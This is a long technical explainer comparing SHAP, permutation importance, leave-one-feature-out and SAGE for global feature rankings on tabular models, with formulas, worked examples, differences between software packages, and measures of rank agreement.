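# Comparing SHAP, permutation importance and leave-one-feature-out across many datasets: where global feature rankings agree, where they disagree, and how to benchmark them

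## What is a global feature ranking, and why compare the methods that make one?

A global feature ranking lists a prediction model's inputs in order of how much each one matters over a whole dataset. Analysts use these rankings to find out what a model depends on when the model is too complicated to read. The best-known ranking methods are SHAP, permutation importance and leave-one-feature-out. They often produce different rankings for the same model and data.

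### Tables, models and losses

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default. Its records form a tabular dataset, with one row for each past loan and one column for each recorded fact. The features are the columns the bank predicts from, such as income, age, loan size and years in the current job. The label is the column that records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm fits a rule that connects the features to the label, and the fitted rule is the trained model. Given a new applicant's features, the model returns a probability of default.

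A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training rows, so the bank sets some rows aside before training as a held-out test set. Accuracy on these rows is a better guide than training accuracy to how the model will do on next year's applicants. The bank measures accuracy with a loss, which is small when predictions are close to the labels and large when they are far off. Squared error is the usual loss for predicting a quantity. Cross-entropy is a common loss for predicting probabilities, and it penalizes confident mistakes most.

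Accurate models for tables are often random forests or gradient-boosted trees, which combine so many decision trees that nobody can read them like a short formula. A post-hoc method tries to explain such a model after training. The alternative is to build a transparent model from the start. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, call a method model-agnostic if it works on any type of model, and model-specific if it relies on the internals of one type.

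SHAP splits each prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across rows and records how much the fixed model's error rises. Leave-one-feature-out (LOFO, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO) retrains the model without the feature and records how much the error rises. LOFO is less strictly model-agnostic than the others because it needs the training procedure as well as the finished model.

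### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model gave an applicant a 30% risk of default. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over the whole dataset. Lundberg and Lee (2017) designed SHAP as a local method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, so a global SHAP ranking needs an extra step. The usual step is to average each feature's absolute SHAP values over many rows. If the signs were kept, a feature that raises the predicted risk for half the applicants and lowers it for the other half would average out near zero, however strongly the model used it.

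*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) points out that most global scores are averages of scores on individual rows. This applies even to permutation importance and LOFO, which look more direct because each compares two error figures for the whole dataset, since an error figure is itself an average of losses. The methods differ in the quantity they average.

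An average can hide differences between groups. Employment history might decide the prediction for young applicants and have almost no effect for older ones, and a global ranking would place it somewhere in the middle. That ranking would summarize the dataset correctly but describe both groups poorly.

### Relevance and importance

*Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2022) uses "relevance" for a feature's contribution to the size of the model's predictions and "importance" for its contribution to the model's performance. Only importance requires the true labels. By these definitions, mean absolute SHAP measures relevance, while permutation importance and LOFO measure importance.

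Suppose the bank's model relies on the branch where the customer applied because of a coincidence in the training rows. Branch changes the predictions a good deal, so its mean absolute SHAP value is high. It doesn't improve accuracy on held-out loans, so its permutation importance there is near zero or negative. Both scores are correct for what they measure. In the second part of the weather study, Flora (2022) accepts some disagreement between methods as justifiable for this reason. *OTCliM* (2024), a project that models atmospheric turbulence, similarly cautions that SHAP values explain the model's prediction and not the true value, so they can be read as facts about the world only if the model predicts well.

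Papers use these terms inconsistently. In *How Reliable and Stable are Explanations of XAI Methods?*, Ribeiro, Cardoso and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between output and label, but then call the lists from all six of their tools relevance rankings, including LOFO's, which depends on labels. Most papers call all such rankings "feature importance".

Researchers also disagree about which rows to score. Goldwasser and Hooker describe permutation importance as an average over unseen data. Flora and colleagues use the training data because they want to learn what the model relies on, not how well it generalises. In their example, a model of road freezing is trained on temperatures from −15 to −10 °C and tested mostly on temperatures from −5 to 5 °C. If the model relies heavily on temperatures below −10 °C, scoring on the test data will not show this. That is a fair argument when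 the test set is mismatched, but the branch example supports using unseen data, because training rows would make the coincidence look useful.

### What people do with rankings

One use of a global ranking is checking a model. The *OTCliM* project computed SHAP values to see whether its trained models had learned physically consistent relationships. A bank might check whether its model relies on a feature that should have no bearing on default, or on one that leaks the answer. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, showed that a global ranking can help locate corrupted features when a model performs unexpectedly badly. If two methods disagree, a suspicious feature may sit near the top of one list and far down the other. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific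 Inference*, cite an earlier study in which practitioners chose between methods largely on superficial grounds, such as publication year or whether the output matched their prior intuition, and a method chosen because it matches intuition can do little to correct it.

Analysts also use rankings to choose features, and may drop the lowest-ranked ones because data costs money to collect. A misleading ranking can lead them to drop features the model needs. Covert and colleagues give the example of two perfectly correlated features that are both strongly predictive. If you remove either one and retrain the model, it can rely on the other, so both get LOFO scores near zero. An analyst who then drops both loses the information they share.

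Scientific claims are more demanding, because the researcher wants to learn about the world and treats the model as a stand-in for it. Goldwasser and Hooker describe a scientist who predicts disease risk from genetic profiles and takes the highest-ranked genes forward for study. The order determines which genes get laboratory funding, and the exact scores hardly matter. Ewald and colleagues work through a milder case using a public bicycle rental dataset with 731 daily observations and 12 features. A random forest explains 90% of the variance in daily rentals on test data. Permutation importance and LOCO both place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among their top six features. But they order them differently, so an analyst gets no single answer about which feature matters most for rentals.

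Even one method can mislead in this setting. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tested 50 models trained on a standard breast-cancer dataset and found that the SHAP order of two closely correlated measurements, worst perimeter and worst area, flipped 48% of the time. If a paper had trained only one model, its choice of which measurement was the stronger predictor would have been close to random.

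Disclosure is another reason to compare the methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a broad survey, identifies understanding the model and regulatory compliance as the two purposes common to all audiences for explanations. Bodria and colleagues (2021) cite the clauses on automated decisions in the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as a source of demand for explanations, but note that lawyers disagree about what the clauses require. A refused applicant would mostly want a local explanation, but a regulator or an internal auditor may ask what drives the model overall. If several rankings are defensible, a bank can choose the one that looks best. One data scientist interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) described such a conflict, in which one explanation puts salary above credit score and another reverses them.

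The same interviews help explain why comparisons use ranks. Of 25 participants, 24 thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. A SHAP value may be in units of predicted probability and a permutation score in units of squared error. We can't meaningfully compare 0.04 on one scale with 0.9 on the other, but we can check whether both methods rank income first.

### Why one dataset cannot settle the matter

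Comparing methods on a single dataset makes it hard to separate the effects of the methods from the effects of the data. For example, a 2024 study by Ribeiro and colleagues used one diabetes dataset of 768 patients and four models, perturbed up to 10% of the test rows, and checked whether each tool's ranking changed. SHAP's ranking did not change for any model, and LOFO's changed most. The paper presents this result as one that generalises to other settings, which is hard to accept on this evidence. The dataset has only eight input features, and when a few features dominate, a ranking could stay the same for reasons that have little to do with the method. SHAP's ranking may also have been stable partly because its score ignores the labels, so a mismatch between rows and labels doesn't affect it.

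Studies provide direct evidence that the dataset matters. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion its title states. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examined why repeated SHAP analyses differ and found that the main cause varied by dataset. On a German credit dataset and a diabetes dataset, it was generally the retraining of the model. On a dataset about incomes and another about borrowers in financial distress, it was SHAP's own computation, so a conclusion drawn from the German credit data alone would have been wrong for these borrowers. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), the quality of local explanations seemed to depend more on the complexity of the data than on the model's accuracy.

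### Why real data come without a reference ranking

Adding datasets does not give us a correct ranking to compare against. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that we can check a model's predictions against known labels, but we can't check an explanation this way because nobody knows the correct one. The bank, for example, has records of who defaulted but not of how much income really mattered.

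A more basic problem than missing records is that "matters" has several meanings. Ewald and colleagues show this with two small constructed examples. In the first, two features are independent coin flips, and the label is 1 exactly when they differ. Either flip alone is no help in predicting the label, but together they determine it. In the second, the label equals the first feature, and the second feature is a slightly noisy copy of the first. The copy predicts the label well by itself but adds nothing if you already have the original. Whether it should rank high or low depends on whether the question is about association with the label or about what the feature adds to the rest, and Ewald and colleagues argue that no single score can measure both. So even when we know exactly how the data were generated, as we do here, there is no single correct ranking until someone chooses the question.

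Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they are correct, because two methods that simulate a missing feature in the same faulty way will tend to agree. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compares global rankings from its own method with SHAP-based ones on five datasets and finds average rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order. It notes that this agreement does not show that the rankings match a true explanation.

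### A short history

Since the nineteenth century, statisticians have used linear regression coefficients to judge which variables matter. Measures for opaque models are much newer. In 2001, Leo Breiman's *Random Forests* offered estimates of variable importance as a first step toward understanding the forest's "black box". His method, an early form of what is now called permutation importance, shuffled a variable's values and measured the change in error. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) recounts that by 2008 critics had pointed out the method's problems with correlated variables and proposed shuffling each variable conditionally on the others.

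Interest in explaining models grew quickly around 2015, and most of the methods compared here took their present form soon after. Leaving out a variable and refitting was already an old idea when *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016; journal version 2018) gave it a statistical basis under the name LOCO. LOCO was meant to measure a variable's importance through prediction alone, without assuming that the working model is correct. Lundberg and Lee published SHAP in 2017, showing that six existing local methods shared one form and that, within that form, only Shapley values satisfied a short list of desirable properties. Researchers soon began to combine local SHAP values into global rankings.

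In 2020 Covert and colleagues introduced SAGE, which applies the same game-theoretic rule to the model's predictive performance instead of its individual outputs. They also placed the older methods in a common framework. Permutation importance and LOFO both measure the effect of removing one feature while keeping all the others, whereas SAGE averages a feature's effect over every possible combination of the other features.

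By then an analyst could choose among half a dozen software packages that each produced a global feature ranking, but had little guidance on how closely the rankings would match. In *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?*, Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021) ran six of these packages on 41 datasets. They reported finding no earlier research that compared the properties of different datasets with the explanations of models built from them.

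## What does each method compute?

All the methods in this comparison score a feature by removing it and measuring what changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 published explanation methods follow this pattern, and that three choices define each one: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and whether it removes features alone or in combination. A global ranking also requires choosing how to average over the rows of the dataset. These choices are largely independent, so Covert and colleagues could mix them to create and compare more than 60 new methods.

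In the formulas below, f is the trained model and d is the number of features. Xⱼ is the feature we are scoring, X₋ⱼ is all the other features, Y is the label and L is the loss. E[…] means an average over the data.

### Shuffling, conditional draws and retraining

Most models can't predict from a row with an empty cell, so a method has to simulate the missing feature. Permutation importance does this by putting the feature's own values in the wrong rows. You first record the trained model's average loss on a set of rows. Then you shuffle column j, leave the labels and the other columns alone, predict again and record the new average loss. The score is the difference:

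PFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here X̃ⱼ is the shuffled column. A single shuffle can give an unusually high or low importance, so analysts usually repeat the step and average the results. They also choose the loss and the rows on which to compute it. The mlr3book textbook's chapter *Model Interpretation* recommends test rows for permutation importance, but adds that the choice between training and test rows matters less for Shapley values of predictions.

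Permutation importance needs no retraining. With d features and R shuffles per feature, it takes 1 + dR passes over the data. If the bank from the previous section has 20 features and 1,000 held-out loans and shuffles each feature 10 times, it needs 201 passes, or 201,000 predictions.

Shuffling a column breaks its link with the label, as intended, but also its link with the other features. If the bank shuffles age, some row may describe a 22-year-old with 30 years in the current job. The training data contains no such applicant, so the model's prediction may be close to arbitrary.

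Conditional permutation importance, which Strobl and colleagues proposed in 2008, avoids most of these implausible rows. It uses the same formula but draws the replacement value from the distribution of Xⱼ given the row's other features, so a person with 30 years in the job gets a plausible age. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package that implements both versions. The user chooses which other features the replacement value must fit. Choosing none gives ordinary permutation importance, and choosing all of them gives the conditional version.

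The true conditional distribution is unknown, so the analyst needs a second model to estimate it, and a conditional score depends on the quality of that model as well as on the model under study. The package offers several such models. One assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which is fast but works only for continuous features. Another uses adversarial random forests, which are slower but can handle a mix of numerical and categorical features.

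Another option is to replace the feature with a fixed value, such as zero or its mean. This takes little compute, and Lundberg and Lee list it as a valid shortcut when the model is linear and the features are independent. In other cases it can give badly wrong results. For example, a credit model would treat an income of zero as a real income rather than a missing one, and would probably predict a much higher risk.

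LOFO avoids artificial values altogether. You delete column j, retrain with the same learning algorithm, and compare the losses of the two models on the same held-out rows:

LOFOⱼ = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here f₋ⱼ is the model trained without the feature. The method requires d extra trainings, so 20 for the bank. Burk and colleagues recommend repeating the fits when the learning algorithm involves randomness, as many do. Ten repeats would bring the bank's total to about 200 extra trainings. An analyst also has to decide whether to retune the algorithm's settings for each reduced dataset or keep the original ones.

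Permutation importance describes one fixed model, while LOFO compares that model with one retrained without the feature, which may have learned to use the remaining features differently. Burk and colleagues distinguish three possible targets: a single fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the true relationship in the population. Statisticians call the quantity a method tries to estimate its estimand. One LOFO run gives a noisy estimate of how much worse the algorithm performs without the feature.

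Goldwasser and Hooker also list a hybrid called permute-and-relearn, which shuffles the column and then retrains the model. The retrained model has the same number of inputs as the original, but one of them is noise.

### Removing features in every combination

Unlike permutation importance and LOFO, SHAP also measures what a feature adds when the model has only some of the other features, or none.

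*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives a small example. A decision tree returns a risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. The prediction for a patient with both symptoms is 60 points above the average, and those 60 points are to be divided between the two features.

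If we learn about the fever first, the expected risk rises from 20 to 40, because half of the patients with fever also have a cough. Learning about the cough then raises it to 80. In this order fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40, and in the opposite order the amounts swap. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, which gives 30 points to each. Lundberg and colleagues showed the tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points, and the most common answer was an equal split.

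For d features, the SHAP value of feature j in one row is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature j joins the features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, this fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single-feature sets, and 1/3 for the set containing both other features.

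Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP's weights are the only ones that satisfy three conditions. The values for a row must add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. A missing feature must get a value of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, its value must not fall.

The formula leaves open what v(S), the prediction from only some of the features, should be. There are two main definitions:

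Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

In both the conditional and marginal versions, the features in S keep their values from the row. The conditional version averages the model's predictions over values of the other features that fit those in S. The marginal version draws the other features from the data regardless of the values in S, as shuffling does. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, their survey of the mathematics behind these methods, that the two definitions agree in general only when the features are independent.

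Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then assumed that features are independent to make it computable. Covert and colleagues note that the SHAP software uses the marginal version by default. A paper can therefore give the conditional formula but report marginal values without anyone noticing.

Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal because it is the only approach they examined that is consistent with the standard rules of probability. It also avoids impossible rows. However, it is difficult to estimate, and it can give a feature credit through correlation even if the model never uses that feature. Marginal removal always gives such a feature zero, which is what you would want when debugging a model. But a zero can be too reassuring. In their paper on SAGE, Covert and colleagues note that a model's score for race may be zero even though the model depends on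 a correlated feature such as zip code. Marginal removal seems better for finding out which inputs a model uses, and conditional removal for finding out which inputs carry information.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Exact SHAP values require a prediction for every set of features, and d features have 2ᵈ sets. The bank's 20 features have 1,048,576 sets, and each loan requires a separate calculation, so in practice analysts use an estimator.

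KernelSHAP works with any model. The user chooses a background sample of rows and how many feature sets to try. For each set, the algorithm keeps the loan's own values for the features in the set, fills in the rest from the background rows, and averages the predictions. It then fits a linear regression to these averages, with one input per feature that is 1 if the feature was in the set and 0 if it wasn't. The regression's d coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

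The regression has to weight the sets correctly. A set of k features gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three gets 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the average prediction and the loan's actual prediction exactly.

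Explaining each row takes one prediction for every combination of a sampled set and a background row. With 2,000 sets and 100 background rows, explaining the bank's 1,000 held-out loans would take 200 million predictions, about a thousand times as many as permutation importance needed. Using fewer sets or background rows reduces this number but makes the SHAP values noisier.

TreeSHAP works only for tree models, where it is much faster. When a tree splits on a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch the row would take, but when the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training rows went each way. Lundberg and colleagues found a way to track all the feature sets in one pass through the tree. For T trees with at most L leaves and a maximum depth of D, this cut the computation from the order of T × L × 2ᵈ steps to T × L × D². A model with 1,000 trees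 and 100 features took a fraction of a second per prediction. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used this speed to compute SHAP values for whole datasets and build global descriptions of a model from them.

TreeSHAP doesn't sample feature sets, so it returns the same values every time for the same model and row. These values are exact only under TreeSHAP's own definition of a missing feature, though people often call the method exact because it doesn't sample. It handles missing features by weighting tree branches, which Covert and colleagues describe as a rough approximation to the conditional distribution. A feature that no tree splits on therefore always gets zero, even if it correlates strongly with features the trees use, in which case its true conditional SHAP value would not be zero. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP can therefore give different values for the same model even with unlimited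 computing time.

Whichever estimator produces the SHAP values, the usual global score is the mean of their absolute sizes over n rows:

Mean absolute SHAPⱼ = (1/n) × Σ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

### Sharing out predictive performance with SAGE

SAGE keeps the Shapley formula but brings in the labels, by changing v(S) from a prediction to an improvement in loss:

v(S) = E[L(f_none, Y)] − E[L(f_S(X_S), Y)]

Here f_S is the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known, and f_none is its average prediction over the whole dataset. The SAGE scores add up to the model's total improvement over that constant prediction. If the model is the best possible, v(S) under squared error is the variance in the label that the features in S explain. Under cross-entropy, v(S) is the mutual information between those features and the label, which is how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the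 label. With an imperfect model, a SAGE score can be negative, meaning that the feature makes predictions worse on balance.

Covert and colleagues estimate the scores by sampling:

1. Draw a row with its label, and put the features in a random order.
2. Start from the average prediction and calculate its loss for this row.
3. Reveal the next feature's true value. Fill in the features that are still hidden from m background rows, average the m predictions, and calculate the loss again.
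4. Credit the feature with the fall in loss, and continue until all the features are known.
5. Repeat with new rows and new orders, and average each feature's credits.

The SAGE paper suggests stopping when the largest standard error among the scores falls below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Each draw in step 1 requires about d × m model calls. For a German credit dataset with 20 features (d), the paper used 512 background rows (m), or about 10,240 calls per draw. SAGE never retrains the model.

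You can also get the same scores by calculating SHAP values for each row's loss instead of its prediction, then averaging them with their signs kept. In experiments by Covert and colleagues, this took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations, because it estimates every row's values accurately before averaging them.

As with SHAP, the definition of SAGE differs from what the software computes. The SAGE paper defines the method with conditional removal, but its experiments draw the hidden features from the marginal distribution. The paper acknowledges that this makes the scores reflect more of the model's mechanism and less of the information in each feature. Burk and colleagues treat marginal and conditional SAGE as separate methods, and a paper that reports "SAGE values" should specify which one it used.

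### What gets averaged, and when

Permutation importance calculates the loss for each prediction made with a shuffled feature value and then averages the losses, whereas SAGE averages the predictions for a row and then calculates the loss of that average. Squared error penalises spread, so averaging the predictions first generally gives a lower loss. Permutation scores under squared error therefore tend to be larger than a one-feature-at-a-time score that averages predictions first.

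A harmful feature can score below zero under permutation importance, LOFO and SAGE, but not under mean absolute SHAP, which drops the signs of the SHAP values before averaging them.

### A two-feature example

We can see the effect of all four choices in an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose the label equals x₁ and the model has learned this rule perfectly, so it ignores x₂. Both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

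For conditional SAGE with squared error, we need the variance that each set of features explains. With no features it is 0. With x₁ it is 1, since x₁ determines the label. With x₂ alone it is 0.9², or 0.81, because x₂ is a good proxy for x₁. With both it is 1. There are only two orders to average:

x₁: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.81) = 0.595

x₂: ½ × (0.81 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.405

So x₂ gets about 40% of the credit in a model that never uses it. The table gives the other methods' scores for the same model and data, assuming unlimited data and perfect estimation.

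| Method | How it removes a feature | Uses labels? | Alone or in combination | What it averages | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Shuffles it | Yes | Alone | Losses | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | Draws values that fit the other features | Yes | Alone | Losses | 0.38 | 0 |
| LOFO | Retrains without it | Yes | Alone | Losses | 0.19 | 0 |
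| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | Draws values regardless of the other features | No | All combinations | Predictions, then absolute SHAP values | 0.80 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | Draws values that fit the known features | No | All combinations | Predictions, then absolute SHAP values | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| SAGE, marginal | Draws values regardless of the other features | Yes | All combinations | Predictions, then losses | 1 | 0 |
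| SAGE, conditional | Draws values that fit the known features | Yes | All combinations | Predictions, then losses | 0.595 | 0.405 |

The permutation score for x₁ is 2, although the label's variance is only 1, because the shuffled value and the true value each contribute a variance of 1 to the error. LOFO gives x₁ only 0.19 because the retrained model can use x₂ instead. Conditional permutation gives exactly twice the LOFO score because, like ordinary permutation, it calculates losses from single random draws.

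Every method ranks x₁ first here, but only the two conditional Shapley methods assign x₂ any importance. Running SAGE with marginal sampling, as in the SAGE paper's experiments, would give 1 and 0 for x₁ and x₂ instead of 0.595 and 0.405.

Researchers disagree about whether 0.405 is a mistake. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, ran a similar simulation with a correlation of 0.6 and gradient-boosted trees trained on 10,000 samples. SAGE again credited the feature absent from the true rule. They argue that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide. By that standard, x₂ should score zero, and a scientist who followed it up in the laboratory would be pursuing a false discovery. Covert and colleagues knew that SAGE can credit unused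 features and wrote that this may sometimes be desirable. For example, if x₁ became unavailable, x₂ could recover 81% of the explained variance.

The right score for x₂ depends on the analyst's question, as it did for the noisy copy in the previous section. Reyero Lobo and colleagues recommend choosing the theoretical quantity before the estimator, which would at least reveal this disagreement before anyone computes a score.

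### Which tool computes which method?

Many published comparisons compare software packages rather than methods, so we need to know what each package returns. Ribeiro and colleagues compared six packages on 41 datasets: dalex, ELI5, Lofo, SHAP, Skater and CIU. The paper's descriptions of dalex and ELI5 don't match the packages' documentation well.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe dalex as a leave-one-covariate-out tool that retrains the model. But its importance function, documented in DALEX's *Dataset Level Variable Importance as Change in Loss Function after Variable Permutations*, permutes the inputs of a trained model without retraining it. *Variable's Importance*, a chapter from the DALEX developers' book, likewise describes removing a variable's effect by resampling or permuting its values. This documentation covers the R package, and Ribeiro and colleagues used Python, but both versions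 come from the same project, so their dalex rankings are almost certainly permutation rankings.

DALEX's *model_parts* scores a sample of 1,000 rows by default. For binary classification, its default loss is 1 − AUC, which depends only on whether the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. A feature that shifts all the predicted probabilities without changing their order would get no credit. The documentation for the older version 1.2.1 gives the sum of squares as the default loss, so the same command could produce different rankings in different versions. That version also reported the raw loss after permutation instead of the increase, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the increase is the raw loss minus the same baseline for every feature.

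ELI5's main function for explaining a whole model is explain_weights. For tree ensembles from scikit-learn, a standard Python library, ELI5's documentation describes what it computes only as "feature importances". According to the release notes in ELI5's *Debug machine learning classifiers and explain their predictions*, the default for models from the XGBoost library is gain, which the developers chose partly to match the importances that ELI5 shows for scikit-learn's gradient boosting. Gain is the total reduction in training loss or impurity from all the splits on a feature. It is calculated from the tree's own records, so it isn't model-agnostic, and it requires no shuffling or retraining. ELI5 added permutation importance as a separate method in version 0.8 in August 2017, according to the changelog on Socket.

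Gain can also rank a feature with less effect above one with more. In a variant of the fever and cough tree, Lundberg and colleagues added 10 points of risk for any patient with a cough. Cough now has more effect than fever, and both mean absolute SHAP and permutation importance rank it first. Gain ranks fever first, because the tree splits on cough at the top and the later split on fever reduces error more. Ribeiro and colleagues describe ELI5 as "assigning weights to decisions", which suggests that they used explain_weights and therefore gain, though they don't name the function.

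Their SHAP rankings are probably TreeSHAP values averaged over rows, because they list the tool as "SHAP/Tree" and applied it only to tree ensembles. They describe Lofo as removing each feature in turn and measuring the effect on performance, which matches leave-one-feature-out. If Lofo does use that method, it is the only one of the six that retrains, and comparing it with dalex compares retraining with permutation.

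Skater, in their account, perturbs a feature and uses entropy to measure how much the predictions change. It is similar to permutation importance, but uses the model's output instead of the label. CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility) comes from decision theory and doesn't use labels either. Its importance index is roughly the share of the model's output range that changing one feature can cover. Given the error about dalex, the descriptions of Lofo and Skater may also be inaccurate and need to be checked against the code that produced the rankings.

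## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

Suppose SHAP ranks five features in the order A, B, C, D, E, and LOFO ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The two methods disagree only on the order of A and B and the order of D and E. Depending on which common measure of agreement is used, the score for these two rankings ranges from 0 to 1, so saying that two methods "mostly agree" means little without naming the measure.

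### Correlation over the whole list

Spearman correlation depends on how far each feature moves between the lists. With d features, and δⱼ for the difference between feature j's two ranks, the formula is

Spearman = 1 − 6 × Σ δⱼ² / [d(d² − 1)]

A, B, D and E each move one place and C doesn't move, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Because the differences are squared, one feature that moves four places lowers the correlation as much as 16 features that move one place each.

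Kendall correlation is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both lists, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Five features make 10 pairs, and only A–B and D–E are in opposite orders, so the correlation is 8/10 − 2/10 = 0.6. Kendall values are usually closer to zero than Spearman values for the same lists, so a Kendall correlation of 0.6 in one paper and a Spearman correlation of 0.8 in another may reflect the same amount of agreement.

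Neither measure accounts for where in the list a disagreement occurs. Spearman would be 0.9 and Kendall 0.8 whether LOFO had swapped only A and B or only D and E, although most analysts would care much more about the top pair. Kumar and Vassilvitskii make this objection about search results in *Generalized Distances between Rankings* and propose versions of the standard distances that are weighted by position. Engineers who study simulation models use the top-down correlation for a similar purpose. It replaces the ranks with scores that fall steeply after first place (2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20 for five features) and then calculates an ordinary correlation. The result is 0.63 if only A and B swap and 0.98 if only D and E swap.

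### Overlap and order among the top features

Top-k overlap is the share of their first k features that two rankings have in common. For SHAP and LOFO here, the top-1 overlap is 0 and the top-2 overlap is 1, because they pick the same two features but order them differently. The difference matters to an analyst who wants to name the most important feature, but not to one who only wants to keep the best two.

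*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* calls this measure feature agreement and defines five others:

- Rank agreement is the share of the top k positions at which both lists have the same feature. It is 0 for our lists at k = 2, and 1/3 at k = 3 because C is third in both.
- Sign agreement is the share of the top k features that appear in both lists and have the same sign, meaning that both methods have the feature pushing the prediction in the same direction.
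- Signed-rank agreement requires the same feature, position and sign.
- Rank correlation is Spearman correlation over a set of features that the user chooses.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in that set that are in the same order in both lists. It is 0.8 for our lists. Without ties, it equals (1 + Kendall)/2.

Rank agreement can be very low even when two rankings are similar. Suppose LOFO puts first the feature that another method ranks last of 20, and both methods put the other 19 in the same order. No feature has the same rank in both rankings, so rank agreement is 0 at every k, but Kendall correlation is 0.8.

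The paper's measures were designed for local explanations, where a score's sign shows the direction of a feature's effect. Two methods can therefore disagree about whether a past bankruptcy raised or lowered an applicant's predicted risk. Sign agreement and signed-rank agreement don't carry over to global rankings, because mean absolute SHAP drops the signs, and the sign of a permutation or LOFO score doesn't show which way the feature pushed the predictions. The other four measures apply to global scores, provided that loss-based scores are ranked by their signed values. The paper ranks features by the absolute size of their scores, which would place a permutation score of −0.02 above one of +0.01.

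The paper also averages each measure over many test rows, whereas global agreement is measured from a single pair of lists for each model and dataset. Average local agreement is a poor guide to global agreement because two methods can disagree about most individual applicants and still produce the same global ranking, if their differences cancel out over the dataset.

Any top-k measure requires a choice of k. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), which compares explanations of text models, describes this choice as an open question. One solution is to average over several values of k. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) does this with average overlap, the mean of the top-1 overlap, the top-2 overlap and so on up to k. For our lists, average overlap is 0.5 at k = 2 and 0.75 at k = 5. The paper also uses Jaccard similarity,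 which divides the number of features in both top-k lists by the number in either, and a top-k version of Kendall.

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the overlaps at small k, which is why *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) uses it instead of Kendall. The weight shrinks by a factor of p at each step down the list, so a smaller p emphasizes the top more. With the weights rescaled to sum to 1 over five features, our lists score 0.47 with p = 0.5 and 0.71 with p = 0.9. The analyst has to choose p instead of k, and that choice affects the result just as much.

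### Ties and features that barely matter

Whole-list correlations are least informative when most features have scores near zero, which is common. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) found that most features scored near zero under most of the methods it ran on databases with several linked tables.

Suppose a model has 20 features and only three of them matter. Two methods both rank those three first, in the same order, but order the other 17 at random. The expected Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.39, even though the methods agree completely on the features that matter.

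The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a tree model uses 10 of its 20 features, and two methods both give the unused features exactly zero importance. Even if the methods order the 10 used features in unrelated ways, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.86, because both methods separate the used features from the unused ones. That separation is real agreement, but a reader who sees 0.86 will probably assume that the methods also agree about which used features matter most.

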